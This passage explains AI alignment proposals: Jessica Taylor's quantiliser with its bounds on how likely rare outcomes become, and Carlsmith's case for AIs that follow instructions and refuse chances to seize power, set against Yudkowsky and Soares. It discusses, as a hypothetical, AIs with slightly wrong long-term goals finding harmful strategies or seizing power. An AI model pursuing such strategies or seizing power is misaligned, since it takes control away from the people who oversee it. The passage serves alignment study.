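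The same ignorance makes it difficult to choose a safety margin, because any stopping point might be too late or needlessly early. One answer is the quantiliser, a design by Jessica Taylor that Cross and colleagues recommend exploring. It picks at random from the top fraction q of options, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the start. With q = 1%, the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000, however highly the objective rates it, and average true welfare is still about 0.9. The guarantee depends on disasters being rare in the starting distribution. The same limit applies to rare successes, so a brilliant plan with a starting chance of one in a billion can reach at most one in ten million.

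In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a nearly worthless world, and that current methods would probably get such goals slightly wrong. He proposes building AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, instead of AIs that people would trust to optimise the whole future. These refusals have to work only in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though specially designed pictures can fool them.

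This tolerates more error, but Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful strategy that its other motives don't rule out. Carlsmith also thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives. The essay responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who agree that building AIs that accept correction is the better aim for now. They expect attempts to build such AIs to fail, but Carlsmith thinks the attempts might succeed, at least for AIs capable enough to help with safety research.
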